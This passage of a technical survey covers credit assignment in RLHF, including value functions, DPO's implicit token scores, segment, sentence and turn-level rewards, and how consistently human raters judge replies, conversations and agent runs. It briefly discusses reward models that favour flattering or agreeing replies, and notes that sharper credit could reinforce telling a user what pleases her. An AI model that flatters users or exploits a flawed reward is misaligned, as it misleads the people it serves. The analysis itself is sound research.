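A *value function* estimates the final score from unfinished text. Suppose its estimate for Ruth's reply starts at 0 and moves to 0.5, −0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 after the four sentences. Crediting each sentence with the change it causes gives 0.5, −1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the same as division A. The changes always add up to the final score minus the starting estimate.

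An ordinary reward model can't reliably score an unfinished reply, because its training uses only the score it produces at the last token. When Nikulkov stopped ordinary reward models halfway through two replies, they picked the preferred one between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nikulkov's method adds two penalties to the usual training. One is the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score. Because the mean minimizes average squared error, this penalty moves each token's score toward the average final score of replies that begin the same way. The other penalty discourages jumps between the scores of neighboring tokens. In the largest model tested, accuracy halfway through rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on finished replies stayed at about 93.5%.

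A model can predict the final score well and still be poor at finding the fault. Nikulkov tested an 8-billion-parameter version on locating the first error in mathematical solutions, and it scored 44.9 out of 100. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3, although part of that gap may be due to its size. The estimates also depend on how the training replies usually continued, and they were less accurate early in a reply.

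RLHF has long used value functions. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains one alongside the language model. Nikulkov used a single model as both reward model and value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without making the language model worse.

### Token scores hidden in the language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the same formula for ideal RLHF as Shapira and colleagues, with its factor of e^(β × reward), and solves it for the reward:

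reward of a reply = (1/β) × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels because it is the same for both replies. It then adjusts the language model until the model's own probabilities account for the raters' choices.

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each token therefore has an implicit score:

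score of a token = (1/β) × log(its trained probability / its starting probability)

With β = 1, if training lowers the probability of "defensive" at one position in the reply from 20% to 5%, the word's score is log(0.25), or about −1.4. If the probability of "brief" rises from 10% to 30%, its score is about 1.1.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what these scores mean in *From r to Q\**. In the ideal case, a token's score is its own reward plus the change in a value function from just before the token to just after it. That change has the same form as the F terms above, with the value function as F. Unlike an ordinary reward model, DPO requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens to add up to 1. If raters had compared every possible reply, this constraint would leave only one set of token scores. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible replies, so the scores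 depend heavily on how the model generalizes.

Nikulkov's tests suggest that this generalization comes with lower accuracy on finished replies. The largest DPO-trained model picked the preferred finished reply 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary reward model. Halfway through a reply, its accuracy was 78.3%, well above the ordinary model's but below that of Nikulkov's method. Among the smallest models, DPO was the most accurate method at the halfway point. A DPO-trained model was also nearly as good as Nikulkov's method at locating errors in mathematics, scoring 43.2. Nikulkov was testing a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

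### Segments and sentences as middle sizes

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score short segments of a reply instead of single tokens. They assume that words within a phrase are easier to predict from the preceding words than the start of a new phrase is, so they start a new segment wherever the language model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a set threshold.

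The reward model scores every segment and is trained so that the average of those scores predicts the raters' choices between whole replies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts each segment's score for its position in the reply and divides it equally among the segment's tokens. For example, a three-token segment with an adjusted score of 0.6 gives each token 0.2.

The average doesn't remove the ambiguity, because many sets of segment scores have the same average. Yin and colleagues chose averaging after looking at examples in their data, and say that other datasets may need a different rule. Their reinforcement learning step adds up the segment scores instead of averaging them. A reply with twice as many good segments could therefore receive twice the reward, even though the reward model had learned only that the average quality was high.

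The obvious way to score a sentence is to subtract the reward model's score before it from the score after it. Qiu and colleagues point out that adding these differences with equal weights just gives the ordinary score for the whole reply, because the scores in between cancel. Their model therefore learns a weight for each sentence, so the score after a sentence affects the total whenever that sentence's weight differs from the next one's. Their model was 2.7% better on average at choosing between replies on a standard benchmark. This is evidence that the weights help judge whole replies, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the sentence scores are right.

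Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, keep an ordinary reward model and divide its score twice, first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, score the reply again, and record the change. Repeat this for up to three words per sentence.
2. Estimate each sentence's influence by relating the changes in score to changes in a numerical representation of the sentence.
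3. Give each sentence a share of the reply's score, using a rule from bargaining theory that keeps any one sentence from taking nearly everything.
4. Have a small neural network divide each sentence's share among its tokens.

The resulting shares change how strongly training pushes each token:

token's advantage = reply's advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × limited relative share]

A relative share of 1 is average, and λ sets how much the shares matter. Suppose the reply's advantage is 1 and λ is 0.5. A token with a relative share of 0.4 then gets an advantage of 0.7, and one with a relative share of 1.6 gets 1.3.

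All shares are positive, so this method can weaken the reinforcement of a bad sentence in a good reply but can't reverse it. The misreading of Tess's message would still become more likely. It might even receive a large share, because when the sentences' influences are unrelated to one another, the bargaining rule makes each share proportional to the size of the sentence's influence, whether the sentence raised or lowered the score.

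### Does finer division amplify noise?

Chen and colleagues argue against dividing credit as finely as possible. They think a very fine division can amplify errors and make training unstable, because raters' preferences are noisy and apply to whole replies.

Concentrating a verdict on fewer tokens can amplify the noise from errors in that verdict. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and only ten affected the verdict. Equal division gives every token a weight of 1, while a sharper division gives ten tokens a weight of 10 and the others 0, which keeps the average at 1. These weights also multiply any error in the verdict. If the tokens' effects on the model are independent and equally large, the variance caused by the error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 100 to 1,000. The typical size of the noise therefore grows by a factor of about 3.2.

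Picking the right ten tokens makes the useful training signal ten times larger, which is well worth the extra noise. If the ten tokens are picked at random, the noise still grows but the useful signal stays the same on average. Fine division is therefore risky mainly when the method for finding the important tokens is poor.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give limited support to their claim. They measured how much the training objective changed from one step to the next, averaged over three runs:

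| Division of the reward | Change per step, first 1,000 steps | Change per step, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RLHF) | 0.0113 | 0.0111 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |

Sentence division ranks as steadier than token division, but the reported spread is larger than the average in every case. For the steadiest method in the first 1,000 steps, the spread is 0.0130, about 13 times the average. Token division also looks steadier than no division, which doesn't fit a simple rule that finer credit makes training less stable.

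The most striking evidence comes from a single training run at more than three times the usual learning rate. Two other token-level methods collapsed, and their rewards stayed below zero for much of the run, while sentence-to-token division remained stable. But this run tested a high learning rate, and the claim is about noisy labels. Testing that claim directly would require adding known amounts of wrong labels and comparing the methods, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

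Their comparisons of finished models also don't settle which size is better. When the AI model GPT-4o-mini judged, the combined method beat sentence-only division by 54.5% to 35.4% and token-only division by a smaller margin, 48.6% to 41.6%. When a reward model judged, the margin over token-only division was larger than the margin over sentence-only division.

### Turns that add noise without information

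In a long conversation, many turns have little effect on the outcome. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn *routine* if the model's choice of action there doesn't change the probability of any final outcome. For example, an agent investigating a failing software test has about the same chance of fixing the bug whether it runs that test alone or the full set. Other turns are *critical*, such as the one where the agent chooses which file to change.

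If training uses one verdict for the whole conversation, each turn contributes

push from a turn = A × u

Here A is the conversation's advantage, and u is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If a turn has two equally likely actions and a single parameter controls the choice between them, u is +½ for one action and −½ for the other, since making one more likely makes the other less likely. The average of u is therefore zero.

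At a routine turn, the action has no bearing on the result, so A and u are independent:

average of (A × u) = (average of A) × (average of u) = 0

Routine turns therefore teach the model nothing on average. In any single conversation, though, A × u is usually not zero. These random contributions don't cancel exactly, and the variance of their sum grows with the number of routine turns.

Suppose that asking Ruth what she told Tess raises the chance of a good ending from 40% to 60%, and that the assistant asks half the time. A good ending scores 1 and a bad one 0, so the average score is 0.5 and the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. The push from this turn is +0.25 in 60% of conversations and −0.25 in the other 40%, so it averages 0.05 in favor of asking, with a variance of 0.06. Each routine turn adds a push of +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so its average is zero and its variance is 0.0625.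 We assume that the same parameter affects every turn, as a simple stand-in for a language model's shared weights.

| Turns in the conversation | Turns that matter | Average push | Typical noise | Conversations needed for the average push to be twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 996 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 5,096 |

A perfect value function would remove this noise. At a routine turn, the expected result is the same before and after the action, so the turn's advantage is zero. At the turn that matters, asking raises the expected result from 0.5 to 0.6 and not asking lowers it to 0.4. The push is then 0.05 in every conversation.

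Pernot and Retault prove a more general version. They call the share of turns that are critical the *decision density*, ρ. With a perfect value function, crediting turns separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows in proportion to 1/√ρ. They tested this in a simple simulated world of doors, where only some choices affected the reward. When one turn in 51 was critical, crediting turns separately made the ratio 17.4 times as high as a single verdict did. When every turn was critical, it was still 2.3 times as high, because a perfect value function also removes noise from chance events after each choice.

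Training speed improved much less. When one turn in 51 was critical, training on a single verdict took about 2.1 times as many steps to reach the target. When every turn was critical, the two methods were equally fast. The value function in this second test was estimated from repeated simulations, so it wasn't perfect.

Errors in the value function bring the noise back. If the errors are random, the advantage of separate credit is proportional to 1/√(ρ + σ²), where σ² measures the noise they add. When ρ is 0.02, the advantage is a factor of about 7 with perfect estimates, ignoring constants, but only about 2.9 when σ² is 0.1. Reducing ρ further would then help little. Systematic errors are worse because they can push the model in the wrong direction.

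These experiments did not use language model agents, and Pernot and Retault did not measure decision density in real tasks. That density may be harder to define in conversations like Ruth's than in programming. A slightly warmer greeting probably won't change whether she writes to Tess, but it may change how much she says in her next message.

### How a bad turn can earn a good mark

A bad turn in a conversation that ends well gets credit it doesn't deserve, and a short calculation shows how much. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the difference between a conversation's result and the average result into three parts:

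result − average = (result − expected result after the turn) + (expected result after the turn − expected result before it) + (expected result before the turn − average)

Only the middle part measures what the turn contributed. Suppose conversations end well half the time. This one has gone smoothly, and the chance of a good ending has reached 80%. The assistant then misreads Tess's message, which lowers the chance to 60%, but the conversation ends well anyway:

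1 − 0.5 = (1 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3

The misreading made things worse by 0.2, yet the turn receives a credit of +0.5. Over enough conversations, the average would correct this.

Li and colleagues remove the effect of earlier turns by returning to the state just before a turn and sampling several alternatives. They train the last turn first and work backward, so the later turns used to credit each choice have already improved. On tasks where agents use software tools, their method did 21.5% better than methods that give one verdict per run and 10.8% better than other methods that credit turns separately.

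Software can often return to an earlier state, but nobody can put Ruth back to the moment before she read the assistant's reply. A simulated user can start again from the same transcript, as in CollabLLM, but the credit then depends on how closely the simulation resembles her.

A transcript alone may not even show whether a choice helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, adapted here. Suppose the assistant's memory records whether Ruth is calm or upset today, but the stored transcript doesn't. The assistant advises her to call Tess when she is calm and to wait when she is upset. Both states are equally common, and every conversation ends well.

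These transcripts fit two opposite explanations. Calling may always work, while waiting would have failed on calm days, which would make calling better on average. Or waiting may always work, while calling would have failed on upset days, which would make waiting better on average. Both explanations predict the same transcripts and results, so collecting more of them would not show which is right. The developer would need the missing memory, or some conversations in which the assistant gave its advice without regard to that memory.

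### Turn-by-turn credit for emotional support

If a developer can measure progress during a conversation, they can credit each turn for the progress it makes. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search for the answer to a question. After each search, a fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely the known correct answer is, given everything found so far. The search gets credit based on the proportion of the remaining gap it closes. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.69, while a change from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02. The changes add up to the difference between start and finish, so extra searches that find nothing can't increase the basic credit. With *TRACE*, one small model's score on a difficult search benchmark rose from 7.2 to 35.6.

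Ruth's problem has no known correct answer, so something else has to measure progress. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, use an AI judge's view of a simulated user's emotional needs. The judge keeps three numbers, for the user's need to feel understood, to receive emotional warmth, and to get active support. When all three reach zero, the user's needs are met. The distance from that point is

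distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

and each reply's immediate reward is the distance before it minus the distance after it. An invented conversation that starts at a distance of 5 shows how this works:

| Turn | Distance afterward | Immediate reward | Reward including later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges the hurt | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.33 |
| 2. Asks what Tess might have thought | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.40 |
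| 3. Helps plan a conversation with Tess | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The last column adds the rewards of later turns to each turn's own reward, multiplying them by 0.95 for each turn of delay. The second turn, the question about Tess, has an immediate reward of −0.5 because it makes Ruth feel slightly worse at first, so it would count as a mistake if judged by that reward alone. But it comes before a useful plan, and with the later reward included, its value is −0.5 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.4.

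MICA combines a turn's immediate reward with its longer-term reward, because the immediate reward misses delayed benefits and the longer-term reward may include later progress that has nothing to do with the question. For each starting situation, the model holds four conversations. MICA compares each turn's longer-term reward with those at the same turn number in the other conversations, because these rewards change systematically as a conversation goes on. It compares each turn's immediate reward with those of all turns in the four conversations. The turn's final advantage is the average of the two results.

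The main experiment gives a fairly clean test of turn-level credit. The comparison method, GRPO, received the same rewards but added them up over the conversation. The intermediate distances then cancel, so GRPO gave every turn in the table's conversation credit based on the overall improvement of 2.5. On a benchmark of long support conversations, the results were:

| Model | Before training | One total per conversation (GRPO) | Turn-level credit (MICA) |
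|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

The training environment was based on the same benchmark, which probably explains part of these large gains. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 74.0 to 75.7. Replacing the AI judge used in training changed the main scores by at most 2.7 points, so the method doesn't depend on one particular judge. But all the judges were language models, and the training used no human labels.

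MICA can identify which turns made a simulated user feel supported. If Ruth would feel most supported by hearing that Tess had betrayed her, the method would credit exactly that sentence. Training with better credit assignment optimizes the chosen measure more efficiently, so a flaw in the measure matters more.

### When is a label on the result nearly as good?

Learning from labels on final results can require only modestly more data than learning from step labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, the amount of data needed increases by at most a factor that grows as a polynomial in the number of steps.

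The main condition is *coverage*, which means the data must include the situations a good model would encounter and the actions it would take. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the data contains the right action at each step half the time. Every right action then appears often, but only one run in 1,024 contains all ten. The proof shows that good coverage of the separate steps can be enough for learning from results, without the many fully correct runs that researchers had reason to fear it would require.

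This is consistent with the four-sentence example, because learning to act well doesn't require the true score of each step. Many different sets of step scores lead to the same best behavior. Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage under any fixed model can serve as its reward, if a developer can check results or sample continuations. This advantage is the step's own reward plus the expected change in that model's value function, so the added terms again cancel and the best behavior stays the same.

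The result has limits in practice because a polynomial factor can be large. For 50 steps, a quadratic factor would be 2,500. The theorem also concerns how much data is needed in principle, and a common algorithm such as GRPO may need much more. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of step labels probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

Coverage is also harder to achieve in conversation than in many other tasks. Different routes through a maze can lead to the same junction, so data from one route helps with another. But a situation in a conversation includes everything said so far, so two conversations almost never reach the same one. Covering each situation near the end therefore means covering nearly the whole conversation. The theorem becomes useful only if different histories can count as the same situation, for example because Ruth is calm in each and has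 decided to talk to Tess.

Human labels are less consistent than those from an answer checker, which gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run again. If raters choose the worse of two conversations with probability e, and their errors are random, the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size, and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many labels, 25% requires 4 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many. If people make more errors when they judge longer stretches, the near-equality between result labels and step labels could largely disappear.

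More labels can't fix errors that consistently lean one way, such as a preference for replies that agree with the user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward can't correct a mistake in the original score, and the same is true of every method here that starts from a reward model.

The theorem treats the result as the sum of the rewards for each step, but a person judging a conversation may not add up its turns. One dangerous suggestion can outweigh nine helpful turns, and a question can be worthless if the assistant ignores the answer. A developer can still learn from such verdicts which conversations people prefer, but any scores for separate turns will partly reflect the assumption that turns add up.

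## How reliably do people judge at each unit?

Random errors by raters increase the number of labels a developer needs, so it matters whether people make more of them at some units than at others. Suppose two people read the same 100 conversations with an assistant and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. *Percent agreement* is the share of conversations that get the same mark from both. This number can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for that:

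kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater rejects 10 of the 100 conversations, and they agree on 88. If they had assigned their marks at random, both would accept a conversation 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. If each rater had rejected half of the conversations, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. Krippendorff's *alpha* makes a similar correction for any number of raters. Like weighted versions of kappa, it can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

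*Test-retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question after a delay. *Sensitivity* is a method's ability to detect a difference between two assistants from a given number of labels. A method can do well on all these measures and still favor the wrong assistant. For example, raters who all enjoy flattery would agree with one another, give the same answers a week later, and reliably pick the more flattering assistant.

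### Why published rates can't be ranked by unit

Agreement depends on the unit, but also on the task, the raters and the number of options. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge replies to people's worries about vaccines. When workers chose the better of two replies or called them equal, they agreed on 57.3% of labels. When they scored single replies from 1 to 5, they agreed on 44.2%, partly because the scores produced more than twice as many ties.

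For a second round, the researchers invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, paid them more and gave them regular feedback. Agreement rose by 16 percentage points to 73.2%, although the unit was still a whole reply. That rise is larger than the gap between the rates that Stureborg and colleagues list for two well-known RLHF projects, 63% for Bai and colleagues and 77% for Ouyang and colleagues. Readers would therefore learn little about units from a table with one published rate for each. Studies that compare units within one design are more informative.

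### The same text, judged whole and in parts

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of checking whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. Three annotators either scored a whole summary or marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the percentage of supported clauses became the summary's score. Across 120 summaries, the annotators' scores for a summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when they judged it whole and 7.8 when they judged it by clause. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

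Averaging explains some of this improvement. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and a rater marks each one wrongly 10% of the time, at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the summary's score has a standard deviation of 6 points. Clause marks can therefore give a steady score for the summary even if raters often disagree about a particular clause. That is enough for ranking systems, but a developer who wants to reward or penalize individual clauses needs agreement on each one. People can also fail to agree when units are too small, as with the exact boundaries of errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

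When people judge conversations, the wording of the question seems to affect how much they agree more than the size of the unit does. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long, and had outside raters judge them by four methods. In the first two, raters scored eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency, from 1 to 5, either for every chatbot message or once for the whole conversation. In the third, they compared pairs of conversations on the same qualities. In the fourth, they answered yes-or-no questions about each chatbot message, such as whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier.

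Agreement was similar whether people scored messages, scored conversations or compared conversations. It was higher for most of the yes-or-no questions. These questions came with practice conversations and a screening test, which may have raised agreement.

The unit affected how many differences between chatbots could be detected. The four chatbots form six pairs, and each pair was judged on eight qualities, so there were 48 possible differences. With the same number of conversations per chatbot, scoring messages revealed 26 statistically significant differences, scoring conversations revealed 18, and comparisons revealed 6. For overall quality, scoring messages distinguished four of the six pairs, while scoring conversations and comparisons each distinguished one. Each conversation contains about 15 chatbot messages, so averaging the message scores probably removed much of the noise.

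Two smaller studies found lower agreement when raters had to keep more of a conversation in mind. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied conversations with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Eight users pursued 30 set goals, and three annotators listened to the recordings. When annotators rated each reply separately, their ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another and at 0.76 with the users' own. When they rated the quality of the conversation so far, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.36.

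That gap is too large to attribute to the unit alone. Each number on the scale for single replies measured how far the assistant had met the user's goal, and annotators could use the user's next words as evidence. Alexa's tasks are also easier to judge than advice to Ruth, because a timer either starts or doesn't.

In the other study, *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), raters judged chatbot replies in emotional conversations against statements such as "Emotional tone matches the situation". For one pair of raters, kappa averaged 0.76 on 88 single-turn items and 0.64 on 112 multi-turn items, and it was lower for the multi-turn items on every statement. The researchers attribute this to longer exchanges, where raters can differ about which turn a judgment should refer to. One reader of Ruth's conversation might judge the assistant's first sympathetic reply, and another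 its blunt last one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two people, and the single-turn and multi-turn items contained different text.

### Five ways to compare two chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested which methods best separate chatbots of different quality. Apart from one method that used chatbots talking to themselves, paid workers chatted with the chatbots in conversations of six turns a side. The five methods were:

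- at every turn, the worker sees a reply from each of two chatbots, chooses one, and continues the conversation from it;
- a rater reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a different chatbot, and chooses the better chatbot;
- a rater makes the same choice from conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself;
- the worker chats with one chatbot and marks each reply for qualities such as being engaging;
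- the same worker rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

The researchers set BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, against three close relatives. The first lacked BlenderBot's minimum reply length, so it wrote shorter messages. The second had only 90 million parameters. The third had the same size as BlenderBot but no extra training on dialogue. The researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better one in every pair, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. When the question was which chatbot people preferred, BlenderBot's win rates were:

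| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks on each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Workers noticed differences in length most easily when they compared two whole conversations side by side, and least easily when they saw only one chatbot. The model without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious to someone who is in the conversation and can see a better reply alongside, but easier to miss when reading someone else's conversation. Judgments of whole conversations were slightly better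 at detecting the subtle difference between the larger and smaller models.

Part of the 93% comes from how the researchers counted. They left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more of the remaining turns, because this separated the models best. When every choice counts equally, the win rates in the first row drop to 63%, 48% and 80%. The 80% is still the highest in its column, but choices between replies no longer detect the difference in length nearly as well as choices between conversations do. Counting by conversation also made the results less repeatable. The win rates had a standard deviation of 13 to 24 percentage points across 45-minute blocks of work, compared with 8 to 11 when each choice counted separately.

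The middle column is hard to interpret for another reason. Earlier tests had found no significant difference between the larger and smaller models, so a win rate near 50% may be correct, and 60% may not indicate greater sensitivity. Smith and colleagues say that three pairs of models are too few to support general rules. They also mixed choices between replies with choices between self-chats. The mixture gave 80%, 54% and 69%, a reasonable compromise that still lacked most of the first method's advantage on the third pair.

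### People in the conversation and people reading it later

An outside rater's judgments of single turns may be a poor guide to how the conversation felt to the person in it. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) studied spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot. Each user rated the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. An experienced annotator then read the transcript, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation. The average of the annotator's marks correlated at 0.50 with annotators' ratings of whole conversations, but at only 0.16 with users' ratings.

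The first figure probably overstates how closely judgments of turns agree with a judgment of the whole conversation, because the marks and the overall rating came from the same reading. The second could be low for several reasons. The researchers point out that annotators could reread the transcript, while users may have forgotten the earlier turns of a spoken conversation. Annotators also couldn't hear tone of voice. An automatic estimate of how positive the users sounded correlated better with their ratings, at 0.38. Ruth and a hired rater could likewise disagree about a conversation without either being careless.

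People also don't seem to weigh all turns equally. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, found that later turns affect ratings of whole conversations more than earlier ones. Smith and colleagues similarly found that in their six-turn conversations, workers' marks on later replies predicted their final rating better than marks on early ones. They suspect recency bias, the tendency of people to give more weight to what they have just read. Later turns may also deserve more weight, since the useful advice often comes near the end. Either way, an error in the second turn is likely to affect a conversation-level label less than the same error in the last turn.

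### Would the same person choose the same reply again?

Agreement on single replies is modest even in datasets that developers use for training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair of replies, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each reply separately. The HelpSteer2 figure includes examples that the public version leaves out because annotators disagreed too much.

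Low agreement between people could come from different tastes or from unstable choices. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) helps to separate the two. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% for replies they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

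A simple model for estimating this noise ignores ties and assumes that a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time. They then make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so agreement in this range can occur without any difference in taste. If the 20% of choices that go against the usual favorite count as errors, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels as with perfectly consistent raters.

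Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a settled preference. They looked at people who had scored the same or similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of similar pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for requests, the figure was 37%.

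The best counterargument is that standard reward models already allow for inconsistent choices. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a probability, so someone who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a score difference of about 1.1. Training on many such choices recovers that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people who are weighing real considerations, such as whether a neutral answer is balanced or evasive. They object that it fails when a person has no view, because there is no preference to recover, and when the choice depends on wording, because more labels then teach the model about wording.

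Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency may favor strict raters over equally thoughtful lenient ones. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their examples also involve scores rather than rankings, and a person whose scores drift from 50 to 80 may still rank two replies in the same order.

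### Mistakes and differences in values

Two raters may disagree about which reply to Ruth is better because one of them missed that a reply misquotes Tess's message. Pointing out the mistake should end that disagreement. They may also disagree because one thinks loyalty to friends matters most and the other puts Ruth's peace of mind first. In that case both may have read carefully, and a third rater would only break the tie. Collecting more labels can average out random mistakes, but when raters' values differ, it measures how opinion is divided, and a majority vote then discards the minority's view.

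Mistakes appear to cause a minority of the disagreements about replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why annotators preferred different replies in two datasets. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a reply, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Formatting and requests with more than one reasonable meaning were other common causes. A disagreement could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately about them (kappa of about 0.6). They also found that ordinary reward models favored one reply about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so a language model trained on those rewards would learn to satisfy only one side of a disagreement.

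Asking raters to label the same items again can help separate the causes of disagreement. If two raters each change their minds between sessions, much of their disagreement is noise. If each sticks to a different choice, they may have different values or understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. A retest won't reveal this, because each person applies their own meaning consistently, but asking raters to explain their choices or asking a narrower question might. Larger units probably leave more room for such differences. A judge of one sentence may only have to check a quotation, while a judge of Ruth's whole conversation has to weigh her comfort against fairness to Tess.

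### Long runs by AI agents

Recent work on agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, shows that people can agree about a very long stretch of behavior if success is clearly defined. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used a written list of requirements to judge whether agents had completed computer tasks involving several programs. Two annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. For agents operating phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement on success or failure. About half of those runs succeeded, so kappa would be roughly 0.77.

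People agree much less about where a failed run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the root cause of failures in long runs by teams of agents with different roles. When two students reviewed the same run, they named the same role in 66.1% of cases and exactly the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two students would rarely pick the same step by chance in such long runs, so they clearly noticed something in common. Still, a developer who penalized the step one student chose would often penalize a step that another student would not have chosen.

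This is compatible with the finding that people score summaries more consistently clause by clause. Those annotators checked each clause against a source, whereas the students had to decide which step had caused a failure that might have become visible only much later. To do that, they had to guess what would have happened if the step had been different. A rater would have to make the same kind of guess to say which of the assistant's sentences had damaged Ruth's friendship.

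*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement on locating faults, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on failed runs by coding agents, including labels on how errors begin and develop. However, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and both annotators checked the same draft. Annotators who leave a draft unchanged agree perfectly, so the kappas partly measure how often they accepted it.

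### The time a label takes

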